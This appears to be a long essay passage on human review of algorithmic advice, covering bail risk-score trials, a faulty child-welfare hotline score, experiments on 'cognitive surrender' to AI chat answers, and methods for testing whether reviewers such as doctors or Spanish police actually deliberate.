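Researchers have also tested a widely used tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), by showing its results to judges in some cases and not in others. The PSA uses a defendant's age and eight facts about criminal history to rate the risk of missing court and the risk of committing a new crime, each from 1 to 6. It also flags a risk of violence. Each jurisdiction then applies its own rules to turn the ratings into a recommendation.

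Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020), in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, reported early results from Dane County, Wisconsin. Court staff gave the judge the PSA only when the case number was even. The judge released about 75% of defendants on a signed promise to return both without the PSA (705 of 943) and with it (705 of 948).

The overall release rate is not enough to tell whether a score has changed a judge's reasoning, because who goes free can change while the rate stays the same. In the first year of cases, Imai and colleagues found tentative evidence that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high risk scores.

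A later trial in four Utah counties found a clearer effect. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) analysed 9,855 cases, counting only each person's first arrest during the study. When the PSA recommended release without cash bail, judges granted such release in 28% of cases if they saw the recommendation and 20% if they did not. (These percentages are calculated from the trial's figures for all cases.) When the PSA did not recommend release, the rates were 16% and 15%. The PSA made judges more lenient mainly where it recommended leniency, as Albright found in Kentucky. But judges still demanded cash bail in 72% of the cases where they saw a recommendation for release, so their own views continued to matter.

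The two trials differed in what else the judges knew. In Wisconsin, the judge held a hearing at which a defence lawyer could describe the defendant's job and family. The Utah judges held no hearing and decided from documents, including a police officer's account of a paragraph or two. A score would plausibly matter more when there is less other evidence. But the Wisconsin judge was already releasing three quarters of defendants, which left less room for a recommendation to increase leniency. The trials cannot show which difference mattered more.

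The Utah study also points out that a risk score predicts what a defendant will do if the judge releases him without bail, but not how much difference bail would make. Suppose two defendants both have a 60% risk of another arrest, and cash bail would reduce the first one's risk to 20% but leave the second one's unchanged. The judge has a reason to demand bail from the first that she does not have for the second, but their scores are identical. If the score leads her to concentrate on risk, she may impose a hardship on the second defendant that protects nobody.

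Imai and colleagues propose "triage scores", which would account for the likely results of each possible decision and how good or bad those results would be. Using this approach, they find that the case for giving judges the PSA generally gets stronger the worse one considers cash bail to be. This is unsurprising, because judges with the PSA used cash bail less. The trial can show that the PSA changed decisions, but whether it improved them depends partly on how one weighs freedom against risk.

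Research on felony sentencing raises the same difficulty. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to risk scores but systematically departed from the associated recommendations, which suggests that they had other aims. The scores did not reduce imprisonment or detectably improve public safety. If a judge gives a young offender a shorter sentence because she believes in second chances, researchers studying reoffending may count her decision as a failure to use the score properly, even though she was weighing something the score leaves out.

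A score's influence can also fade. In a 2019 version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac reported that people with higher scores received longer sentences and those with lower scores shorter ones, but that judges seemed to use the scores less over time. Green and Chen's experiment was too short to detect such a decline.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

The best-known evidence that people can resist a wrong score comes from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that used administrative records to rate each report from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk that a child would have to leave home was high enough, the tool labelled the report a "mandatory" investigation, but a worker could still decline to investigate if a supervisor approved.

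The county later discovered that a technical fault had been feeding the tool wrong information, so some workers had seen scores that were too high or too low. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with the decisions workers made, using 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers took the tool into account. They investigated about 45% of reports both before and after its introduction, but their choices followed the scores more closely afterwards. Of the reports that should have carried the mandatory label, they investigated 58% before the tool and 71% after it.

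The hotline workers also did not follow the score blindly. Among reports that showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, but only about 30% of the others. Other staff then visited these investigated families and decided to offer services to more than half of those whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. The hotline workers therefore seem to have recognised real needs that the displayed score did not reflect.

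Workers were less successful when the score was too high. Except in the highest range, they investigated these reports about as often as reports with correct scores. They still investigated 57% of the reports wrongly labeled mandatory, compared with 66% of all reports with that label. Some of those families may have needed a visit for reasons the score didn't cover, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to refuse one. But the figures are stronger evidence that workers caught cases the tool had underrated than that they spared families unnecessary investigations.

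### When people correct a score

De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they had their own evidence. They heard the call, which the tool did not use, and they could look up the administrative records themselves, so they could still see a family's history when the fault had left it out of the score. The workers had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. New staff who have always had a score may not develop the same skill, and the study could not test them.

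Not every study finds that people improve on a score. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of those judges made overrides that were no better than random.

These results may be compatible, because the two studies tested different abilities. The hotline workers mainly noticed when a score didn't fit the family they were assessing. To beat a working algorithm, a bail judge has to predict a stranger's behaviour better than a statistical model built from many past cases. People may be good at recognising a faulty score even if they are poor at improving on a sound one. The benchmarks also differed. De-Arteaga and colleagues mostly compared decisions with what the tool would have shown without the fault, whereas the bail study compared them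 with the algorithm's own performance.

What a person knows about a case and has time to check probably matters more than the formal procedure for overriding a system. Ease of override does not explain the difference between Kentucky and Allegheny County. Kentucky's judges could override the recommendation by saying a few words, but it still changed many of their decisions. Allegheny County's hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval, yet declined to investigate about a third of the reports that carried the mandatory label. Kentucky's judges decided within minutes by phone, and De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which time pressure and complex tasks made people rely too heavily on automated advice.

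The effect of accountability seems to depend on what people have to answer for. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which accountability reduced automation bias, and suggest this could matter for elected judges. But evidence from judicial elections indicates that voters' attention can make judges follow recommendations to detain, with little change in misconduct. A judge who has to explain her reasons to a colleague may read the file more carefully, but if she worries only about bad press over a released defendant, detaining him is safer for her whatever the file contains.

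Limited resources may also have protected the hotline's decisions. The county investigated about as many reports as its staff could handle, so the tool mostly changed which families they visited. Albright points out that judges deciding bail have no such fixed number. If a score leads a judge to give risk more weight, she can detain more people in total.

People sometimes resist a score without deliberating. Green and Chen cite research in which judges resisted risk tools because they disliked the idea that the tools might replace or monitor them. A judge who rejects every score for that reason has weighed the evidence no better than one who follows every score. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a study of judges who resisted such a tool, reports that judges follow recommendations inconsistently for different types of defendants, so their overrides can introduce unfairness that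 the score didn't have.

The hotline workers' advantages would help Leo if his score were wrong. A judge with his file, enough time and experience of deciding without scores might find the hospital letter and disregard the 0.9. Those advantages would help him less if the score were an accurate 0.6 and had only made her think more about risk, because she would find no error to correct. She would have to notice that she was giving his job and children less weight than she had meant to, and Green and Chen's participants apparently did not notice such a change in themselves.

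## Ready answers and drafts

Leo's judge saw a number and had to decide what to do about it. Suppose the court's system instead gives her a finished order, with four paragraphs of reasons, that releases Leo if he phones in every week. She can sign the order, edit it or throw it away, so she has as much authority as before, but she no longer has to reach a decision of her own.

### Producing an answer and approving one

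A notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen. How much is the pen? It costs 10 cents, but the number that comes to mind is 20 cents. If the pen cost 20 cents, the notebook would cost $2.20 and the total would be $2.40.

Someone answering the puzzle alone has to come up with a number and may notice the mistake while doing so. A person who reads "the notebook costs $2, which leaves 20 cents for the pen" can accept the answer if she sees nothing wrong with it. If she checks it, adding two prices takes less thought than solving the puzzle. Many problems are harder to solve than to check, which is a good argument for ready answers in general.

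But a reviewer can accept an answer without checking it. Her chance of catching an error is the chance that she checks the answer times the chance that a check would reveal the error. If her checks reveal 90% of errors but she checks only half the answers, she catches 45%. Training her to check better can't raise that figure above 50%.

Many decisions also have no check as simple as adding two prices. If a fellowship panellist starts with a draft that praises the winner's originality, she may find each sentence plausible and approve it without asking whether the runner-up was more original. Osmani (2026), in *Cognitive Surrender*, describes the same experience among software engineers who use AI to write code. They adopt the system's output as their own, and "there is nothing you feel is left to check".

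### Offloading and cognitive surrender

People have always used tools to save mental effort, a practice psychologists call cognitive offloading. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives the examples of saving passwords on a computer and tilting one's head to read sideways text. For reasoning tasks, *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) limits the term to cases in which people hand over a narrow, well-defined part, such as the arithmetic, and keep control of how they solve the problem. A panellist who has a model add up the referees' marks is offloading in this sense.

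*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, a Wharton School preprint by Shaw and Nave (2026), introduces the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. It adds AI as "System 3" to psychology's familiar division between System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. In offloading, a person thinks about the problem, consults the AI and then thinks about its output, whereas in surrender the person glances at the problem, consults the AI and submits its answer.

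Surrender also differs from deference, in which a person accepts a verdict because she thinks its source is better placed to judge. A panellist who knows no chemistry may have good reason to accept a chemist's view of a proposal. Shaw and Nave allow that surrender can be sensible too when the system is statistically better than the person. Shaw told Knowledge at Wharton that turning off thought can be good in many cases, and that the question is when. Offloading, surrender and deference are hard for researchers to tell apart because all three can end with a person typing the answer the AI gave.

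### Shaw and Nave's experiments

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total, including a small online replication of the first. Participants answered seven puzzles like the one about the pen, reworded to make them harder to recognise. In the AI conditions, a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared beside each puzzle, and participants could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made the assistant give either the correct answer or the intuitive wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation.

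In Study 1, 121 people worked without AI and 238 had the chat window, which they opened on slightly more than half the puzzles. When they opened it, they followed the assistant 92.7% of the time if it was right and 79.8% of the time if it was wrong.

Study 2 gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. On a puzzle without AI, their accuracy was 32.6%, compared with 46.9% for people with no time limit. Under time pressure, participants who had used the chat at least twice got 71.3% right when the assistant was correct, but only 12.1% when it was wrong.

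In Study 3, some participants received 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They overrode the assistant's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for participants who received neither the rewards nor the feedback.

| Puzzles answered correctly | Without AI | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
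| Study 3, no incentives or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Study 3, with incentives and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

The last two columns include puzzles on which participants never opened the chat.

In Study 1, people who said they trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong answers, while those who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to. Access to the chat raised average confidence by 11.7 points, from 65.3% to 77.0%. It raised accuracy by only about 5 points, to about 51%, because the assistant was right about half the time. Participants who happened to get more wrong answers from the assistant were not significantly less confident.

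### How many mistakes the AI caused

The 79.8% figure overstates the AI's influence, because many people would have given the assistant's wrong answers anyway. *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation* (2026) cites earlier results in which 455 people answered similar trick questions without help. They gave the intuitive wrong answer 55% of the time and the correct one 38% of the time. Those questions were different, but more than half the unaided answers in Study 1 were also wrong.

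Participants also chose when to open the chat, and may have done so mostly when they were unsure. The difference between the randomly assigned groups is a better measure of the AI's effect. Wrong advice lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, from 45.8% to 31.5%.

That average includes the puzzles on which nobody opened the window. If an unopened window made no difference, the whole effect must come from the 52.8% of puzzles on which people did consult the assistant and it was wrong:

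14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points

So out of 100 consultations in which the chat gave a wrong answer, participants followed it in about 80, but the advice turned a right answer into a wrong one in only about 27. In most of the other cases where they followed it, they would probably have been wrong anyway. The assumption about the unopened window seems reasonable, because people in Study 2 who rarely used the chat did about as well as people without it.

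The same calculation for correct advice gives a gain of about 46 points (25.2 / 0.544). Together, the two figures imply that people would have solved a little under half of these puzzles alone. Correct advice fixed more than 85% of the answers that would have been wrong, while wrong advice changed just under 60% of those that would have been right. This rough estimate ignores anyone who did the opposite of what the advice suggested. Still, participants resisted bad answers more than good ones, which is hard to reconcile with Shaw and Nave's description of people who stop deliberating altogether. Even so, a fall of 27 points is large for an optional chat window.

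### Whether the participants had stopped thinking

Shaw and Nave infer surrender from the answers people submitted. When participants consulted the assistant and it was wrong, following it counted as surrender, and overriding it with the correct answer counted as offloading. Across the studies, 73.2% of these cases counted as surrender and 19.7% as offloading. In the other 7.1%, people rejected the assistant's answer but gave another wrong one.

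Suppose Dana works on the pen puzzle for a minute, gets the wrong answer of 20 cents, then checks the chat and finds 20 cents there too. She has thought about the problem and sought a second opinion, but the study counts her as having surrendered. Her neighbour, who copies the assistant's answer to the puzzle without reading it, isn't counted because that answer is correct.

A wrong answer on such puzzles is also weak evidence that someone didn't think. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues timed 391 people on the original three-question version of the test and found that response time correlated only weakly with accuracy. Some people evidently think for a while and still give the intuitive answer.

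The results on incentives are open to a similar doubt. Incentives and feedback doubled the rate at which participants overrode wrong answers, but they also raised accuracy without AI from 42.4% to 64.2%. People may have overridden the assistant more often because they were solving more puzzles, not because they had become more suspicious of it. Wrong advice lowered accuracy, compared with working alone, by 11.7 points without incentives and feedback and by 18.7 points with them. Each participant gave only one answer without AI, so the difference between the two drops is uncertain, but there is no sign that incentives and feedback made wrong advice less harmful. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback.

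Finally, following the assistant may have been reasonable. In the earlier results, ChatGPT-4 answered 96% of trick questions correctly, far above the human average. A participant who knew that chatbots were good at puzzles had a sound reason to defer, and she couldn't have known that hidden instructions made this one wrong half the time. According to Wharton Executive Education (2026), Shaw describes AI as speaking with confidence and carrying "few markers of doubt", so she wouldn't have suspected the errors from the assistant's tone either. Testing whether people stop following an assistant once they have evidence that it is unreliable would help distinguish reasonable deference from surrender.

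### People who already had an answer

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with a different design. Students first answered 30 two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with OpenAI's GPT-4.5. The researchers had told the model to argue for a particular answer and allowed it to say false things. Because the students had already answered, the researchers could see when the model changed a student's answer.

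In the third experiment, with 420 students, the model argued for either the right answer every time or the wrong one every time on the first four questions. On the fifth, which the student had earlier answered correctly with great confidence (95% on average), it always argued for the wrong answer. Only some students learned the correct answer after each question. For comparison, some had no conversation and saw only a one-line hint stating which answer was correct.

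| Students who switched to the wrong answer | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| One-line hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| One-line hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students who got feedback became much harder to mislead after the model had been wrong four times. Without feedback, the model's record made no significant difference. So the students could withdraw their trust, but they needed somebody to tell them when the model was wrong. Feedback also had a downside, since students who had learned that the model was right four times were the easiest to mislead on the fifth question.

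These results avoid the main problem with the 79.8% figure. Jones and colleagues estimate how often people would switch by chance as (1 − *c*) / 2, where *c* is the person's initial confidence. For a student who was 95% confident, that is 2.5%. In the conversations without feedback, 38 to 48% switched away from a correct answer.

But it would be odd to say that all of these students had surrendered. Most of them ignored the one-line hint, which gave them nothing to weigh. The conversation included arguments, and someone who changes her mind because of an argument has weighed a reason, even if it was a bad one. In two earlier experiments, the model's first attempt to change a student's mind succeeded 84% of the time when it was arguing for the truth and 57% when it was not. This suggests that students were somewhat sensitive to the quality of the argument, though the gap disappeared on questions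 where they had little confidence to begin with.

The switching rates suggest that a ready answer is most influential when it comes with a fluent explanation, as the answers in Shaw and Nave's experiments did. Explanations are supposed to help people check an answer, but people who can't tell a good explanation from a bad one may become more confident in a mistake. The rates don't show how often people are misled in daily life, because an ordinary assistant isn't instructed to deceive its users.

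### Saying "I don't know"

Sometimes the right response is to decline to answer. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, point out that Shaw and Nave did not measure this. They ran five experiments in which 3,132 people answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text, so the model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, was almost always wrong. (Stronger models from 2026 got many of the questions right, but all three that the researchers tried failed the hardest one.)

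In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could ask it for advice. In a replication that used wrong answers written in advance, the rate fell from 44% to 3%. In the second experiment, when people had no incentives, access to AI reduced correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9.

The researchers also tried paying people for accuracy. Participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing if they declined. If *p* is the probability of being right, the expected payment in cents for answering is

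10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10

so a person should answer only if *p* is above one half. Even without AI, participants in the second experiment answered too readily by this standard, since they declined 21% of the time and their answers were more often wrong than right. With AI, they declined 2% of the time. When the researchers reminded people of the payments before every question, in the third experiment, the rates were 41% and 8%. Incentives led people to ask for advice less often and to get more answers right, but declining remained rare whenever advice was available.

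In the last experiment, the advice appeared automatically instead of when participants chose to consult the AI, so the comparison doesn't depend on who asked for help. People declined 35% of the time without the advice and 1% of the time with it. Here people were relying on plausible answers they had not verified. The warning about "epistemia" lacked this kind of evidence when Loru and colleagues tested models on news sites.

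Marcoccia and colleagues' claim that their design rules out sensible delegation, because the advice was usually wrong, seems too strong. A participant who didn't know the advice was unreliable could sensibly have trusted it. If a friend who had just watched the film told you that the uniform was blue, you would no longer say "I don't know", and nobody would accuse you of abandoning your judgment. The experiments show that a wrong answer can remove people's doubts as effectively as one might expect a right answer to. To show that participants were careless, one would need to know how reliable they had reason to think the AI was.

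Doubt often prompts people to look something up or ask a colleague. If a ready answer removes a reviewer's doubt, she has no reason to do either, whether or not her trust in the answer was reasonable.

### From answers to drafts

Unlike the answer to a puzzle, a draft contains many statements and leaves out many others. Suppose a patient writes to her doctor that her new blood pressure tablets make her dizzy. A system drafts a reply saying that dizziness is common in the first weeks and advising her to stand up slowly. The doctor reads the draft, finds every sentence correct and sends it. If the doctor had written the reply herself, she might have asked whether the patient had fallen or was taking anything else.

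The draft leaves something out but contains no errors. To notice what is missing, the doctor has to think about the patient as well as the text, which is most of the work of writing a reply. Failing to notice it would be an error of omission, in the terms used for risk scores. Such a failure is harder to study than a wrong answer to a puzzle, because researchers would need to know what the doctor would have asked.

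The doctor might also have decided that she couldn't advise the patient without an examination, which would be her equivalent of "I don't know". A draft that already offers advice makes this response less likely to occur to her, if the findings about film questions carry over to medicine. They may not fully, because a doctor knows far more about dizziness than the participants knew about film costumes, and she is responsible for the consequences. A clinic could make the option more prominent by having the system draft two replies, one of which asks the patient to come in.

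Feedback is also usually poor. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiment learned to distrust a bad adviser when they saw the correct answer within minutes. If the doctor's reply misses an interaction between two drugs, the patient may stop taking the tablets and never mention it, or go to another clinic. The doctor could approve hundreds of drafts without learning which ones she should have changed, so her confidence in the system would depend mainly on how the drafts read.

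Drafts can still help deliberation. A panellist who reads a draft defending the winner may notice that every reason in it applies equally to the runner-up, and reopen the question. Shaw and Nave also expect AI output to prompt more thought when it contradicts what a person believes. This requires the panellist to have a belief already, so some procedures ask reviewers to record their own view before they see the system's.

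Such a procedure takes time, and organisations usually adopt drafting systems to save it. Suppose the doctor needs 6 minutes to write a reply and 4 minutes to review a draft carefully, and has to rewrite one draft in five from scratch. Her average time per message is then

4 + (0.2 × 6) = 5.2 minutes

so in an eight-hour day she can handle 92 messages instead of 80. If she also spends 2 minutes on each message forming her own view before she opens the draft, the average rises to 7.2 minutes and she would be faster without the system. The real numbers will vary, and a routine request for a repeat prescription may need hardly any thought. But in cases that call for judgment, much of the time that a draft saves is time the doctor would have spent deliberating.

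The greater danger is that the clinic sets her workload by how fast the system can write. If it expects 240 replies a day, she has 2 minutes for each, half of what a careful review takes. Shaw and Nave's study suggests that she would correct fewer mistakes under such a limit. When participants had consulted the assistant and received a wrong answer, they rejected it and found the right one only 6.2% of the time under time pressure, about a third of the rate without it. Some may have run out of time, because the researchers counted an unfinished answer as wrong. The doctor is less likely to leave a reply unfinished, because a complete draft is already on the screen. She can still read some drafts properly, but she has to choose which ones before she knows where the mistakes are.

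## Testing whether a person's review affects the decision

The clinic could count how many drafts the doctor sends unchanged, but that wouldn't establish whether her review affects the decision. A figure of 95% could mean that she approves drafts without scrutiny or that the drafts are good. The count covers only the drafts she received, so it doesn't show what she would have done if she had known something different about the patient.

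### If her reasons had been different

Like the fellowship panel's choice, the doctor's is nominal if her own reasoning makes no difference to the outcome. Her deliberation affects the outcome only if different reasons would have changed it. Suppose the receptionist had told her that the patient with the new tablets fell last week, a fact the drafting system did not have. Her review mattered if she would then have written a different reply. If she would have sent the same draft, her review did nothing to protect the patient from that omission, however long she spent on it.

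The idea comes from work on moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people are responsible for an action when it results from a decision process that is their own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Such a process must lead the person to recognise strong reasons for acting differently, and to act on them, in a fairly broad range of circumstances. Someone with agoraphobia may see a person in the street who needs help and recognise that she ought to go out, but be unable to act on that reason.

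A reviewer can fail in the same two ways. The doctor may not notice that the fall matters, or she may notice but be unable to change the reply, for example because the software sends every draft after two minutes whatever she has typed. A test therefore has to check that her verdict depends on her reasons and that the outcome depends on her verdict. It also has to check whether anything other than reasons changes her verdict, because a doctor who rejects more drafts when she is hungry affects the outcome without deliberating.

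Philosophers who write about autonomous weapons have applied the idea to whole systems of people and machines. Under their "tracking" condition, people have meaningful control over a system only if its behaviour would vary with the relevant human moral reasons, however much software lies between the person and the result. The term comes from Robert Nozick's account of knowledge, in which a belief tracks the truth if you would hold it if it were true and would not hold it if it were false. But the reasons can belong to a designer, a commander or a legislator. The clinic's system might therefore satisfy the condition because experienced doctors wrote its rules, even if the doctor who signs the replies contributes nothing. Patients might still receive good care, but her review would not be effective.

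A doctor who decides to send every draft reply unread might still be responsible for the replies, just as someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to answer for relying on the coin. She has adopted a policy, perhaps after careful thought, but she has not deliberated about the particular patient.

### What an acceptance rate can prove

Suppose the decision is simply whether a patient needs to come in. The doctor alone would be right 80% of the time, and the system is right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

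(0.8 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.74

Hard cases may mislead them both, which would raise the figure. Agreement is highest if the doctor is wrong in every case where the system is wrong, and in another 10% besides. Both are then right in 80% of cases and wrong in 10%, so they agree in 90%. For a person with accuracy *a* and a system with accuracy *b*, the ceiling is

1 − |*a* − *b*|

If the doctor accepts the system's answer 95% of the time, it must have influenced her, because at least 5% of her decisions differ from those she would have made alone. An acceptance rate of 85% doesn't prove any influence, since she could have agreed with the system that often without seeing its answers. Proving influence requires knowing how accurate the doctor alone and the system are on the same cases. If the doctor alone were right 88% of the time, she could agree with the system in up to 98% of cases without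 being influenced, so a 95% acceptance rate wouldn't prove influence.

The system's influence on the doctor can also be reasonable. If their errors were unrelated, the doctor and the system would disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the system would be right in 18 of those. If the doctor knew this and had no other way to tell which of them was right, she should side with the system every time. She would have good reason to accept 100% of its recommendations, but the clinic would get the same decisions without her.

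She can do better than the system only if she can tell when to hold out. Suppose two doctors each override the system 50 times in 1,000 cases. One is good at spotting its mistakes, and the other picks at random among the cases where she disagrees:

| In 1,000 cases | Spots mistakes | Picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 95% | 95% |
| Overrides that are right | 35 | 15 |
| Overrides that are wrong | 15 | 35 |
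| Final accuracy | 92% | 88% |

The acceptance rate can be the same whether a person's review improves the system's decisions or makes them worse. In yes-or-no decisions, overriding the system helps only if the person is right more than half the times she does it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) similarly distinguish reliance, which is taking the advice, from *appropriate* reliance, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect and act accordingly.

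### Police risk ratings in Spain

Spanish police have used a system called VioGén since 2007 to assess the risk facing women who report violence by a partner or former partner. An officer marks 35 indicators as present or absent, and the program uses fixed weights to combine the answers into one of five risk levels, from "not appreciated" to "extreme". The officer can change the level, which determines what protection the woman gets. According to Eticas' external audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, officers keep the automatic level in 95% of cases, so the decision is in effect left to an algorithm.

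The figure is probably about right. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited data, but officials gave about the same number in The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. The two figures may come from the same source.

To know whether 95% proves influence, we would need to know how officers would rate the same women without the score, and none of these sources gives that. The earlier formula is hard to apply, because nobody knows the correct risk level for each woman. Another ceiling does not require correct answers. If the system gives level *k* to a share *p*ₖ of cases, and officers working alone would give it to a share *q*ₖ, the most they can agree is

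Σ min(*p*ₖ, *q*ₖ)

where the sum covers all five levels. Eticas reports that VioGén put 45% of cases at the lowest level. If officers alone would have put 30% there, they could agree with the system in at most 85% of cases, and 95% acceptance would prove influence. If they would have put 43% there and matched the system closely on the other levels, it would not. The police could find out by having officers rate a sample of cases before they see the score.

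The acceptance rate may also understate the officers' influence, because they fill in the questionnaire. An officer who thinks a woman is in danger could mark a doubtful indicator as present and raise the score without overriding it. Eticas says that women are often in shock when they answer, and over 80% of those it interviewed reported problems with the questionnaire. The officer's interpretation of unclear answers could therefore affect the score a good deal.

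An override doesn't show that anyone reflected, either. Del Pozo Pérez (2023) describes a case in which Spain's National Court ruled against the Interior Ministry in 2020. A woman had asked for a protection order, and VioGén rated her as low risk. The officers lowered the rating to "not appreciated" without making further enquiries. A count of overrides would include this as human judgment correcting the machine.

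The Star also reports a judicial review of 98 killings of women, 55 of whom VioGén had rated at negligible or low risk. A low score therefore didn't guarantee safety, but to judge the officers' review we would need to know what information they had. An officer who accepted a low score despite a threat in the woman's file that the 35 indicators didn't capture missed a reason to override it. But even a careful officer might have accepted the score if the file contained nothing alarming.

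All these figures describe the older system. Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025) established a new protocol in January 2025, and El Periódico de Ceuta's *Incremento en la protección policial a madres víctimas de violencia de género* reports that the new model abolishes the "not appreciated" level. Officers may not accept the new ratings at the old rate.

### Six ways to test a reviewer

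An organisation that wants more than an acceptance rate has several tests available. The clinic could use each of them on its doctor:

| Test | What the clinic does |
|---|---|
| Seeded errors | Puts a wrong dose in some drafts and counts how many she catches |
| Withheld advice | Gives her no draft for a random tenth of messages and compares her replies |
| Hidden reason | Tells her something relevant that the system doesn't know |
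| Prior decision | Has her record her own advice before she opens the draft |
| Time and attention | Measures how long she looks at each message, and where |
| Stated reasons | Asks her why she approved the draft |

Seeded errors, which Shaw and Nave used in their puzzles, can show that a reviewer isn't checking. But they test only for the kinds of mistake the tester thought to plant, so a doctor who catches every wrong dose may still never ask about falls. A handful of seeded errors also proves little, because a reviewer who catches 45% of errors will miss five in a row about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). If the doctor learns that some drafts contain planted errors, she may read more carefully until the test is over. The clinic also has to intercept the errors she misses before they reach a patient.

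Withholding advice at random, as courts did in the Wisconsin and Utah bail trials, shows how much the advice changes decisions on average, without anyone having to know which decisions were right. This test can't distinguish a doctor who weighed a drafted reply from one who copied it, since both would have written something different without the draft. The average can also stay the same when changes in opposite directions cancel out, as may have happened in Wisconsin.

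Adding a hidden reason comes closest to meeting the criterion, because it changes what the person knows without changing the system's output. The clinic could write pairs of invented messages with identical draft replies and add a note about a fall to one of each pair. If the doctor changed the reply much more often when she saw the note, her reasons would be affecting the outcome. The faulty scores in Allegheny County were close to a natural experiment of this kind, because the hotline workers had heard calls that the tool did not use.

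A failed test of this kind is harder to interpret. The doctor may consider the fall unimportant, or she may respond to other, untested reasons. She could also pass by following a fixed rule, such as bringing in everyone who falls, without weighing any reasons. The clinic would learn more by including cases in which the reasons conflict, such as a fall in a patient for whom the journey is risky.

Researchers most often have people decide, see the advice and decide again, as in 20 of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis examined. This shows who changed their mind and whether they were right to, but the procedure alters the behavior it is supposed to measure. A doctor who normally opens the draft first now has her own view to defend. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, cites two experiments in which time pressure may have made people stick to whichever came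 first, the recommendation or their own initial decision. Most of this research also provides little evidence about professionals, because 20 of the 22 studies used novices.

Timing can show that a person didn't review a case, but it can't prove that they did. Suppose an insurance doctor confirms a refusal two seconds after first opening a ten-page file. He can't have read it, so nothing that appears only in the file could have changed his mind. If he takes five minutes, he may have read every page or spent the time on something else. The insurer would also need to know when he first opened the file, because a doctor who had studied it the day before could confirm the refusal within two seconds of reopening it.

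Measures of attention have a similar problem. Xu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Agency Surrender*, propose tracking how unpredictably a person's gaze moves between parts of the screen. They warn that a high value can mean the person is either comparing the evidence or confused, and suggest adding pupil size and brain imaging to tell the two apart. They have not tested this. Even a perfect measure of effort would not show whether the effort could have changed the decision.

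### What people report about their own reliance

The easiest test is to ask people, but they may give reasons that had no part in the decision, and a language model can now write those reasons for them. The results also depend heavily on the questions. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, followed 43 software engineering students at the University of Victoria through a semester-long team project in which they could use AI freely. The students answered surveys before the project and after each of its two phases, and eight of the 16 teams took part in focus groups at the end.

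Students' answers to the closed, rating-scale survey questions gave little sign that anyone had let AI replace their own judgment. Nearly everyone said AI had saved time or helped their team reach its goals. The clearest sign of a problem was that 15 students after the first phase, and 14 after the second, disagreed that it had helped them learn software architecture.

In the focus groups and written answers, some of the same students described accepting code they could not evaluate and getting stuck in programs they had made but didn't understand. One wrote that their team had "vibe coded to its most extreme level" until the project failed. The whole team then spent three hours watching a tutorial on the framework they were using, and only then concluded that the AI handled that framework badly. Before the tutorial, they could have approved or rejected the AI's code, but they had few reasons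 of their own for doing either.

Cassee and colleagues conclude that surveys like theirs are not suited to detecting surrender. The wording of their questions is probably part of the reason. They asked about saved time, learning, team goals, the effort of checking and AI's influence on design, but not whether students could explain the code they had handed in or when they had last rejected a suggestion. Better closed questions might have detected surrender. The focus groups can't show how common it was, because the teaching team helped choose the teams and left out some with internal conflicts, and the researchers did not compare what students said with an independent test of their understanding.

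### Making people think before they accept

Some designs, called cognitive forcing functions, try to restore deliberation by interrupting people before they accept a system's advice. These designs also serve as tests, because they often record what the person thought before seeing the advice or apart from it.

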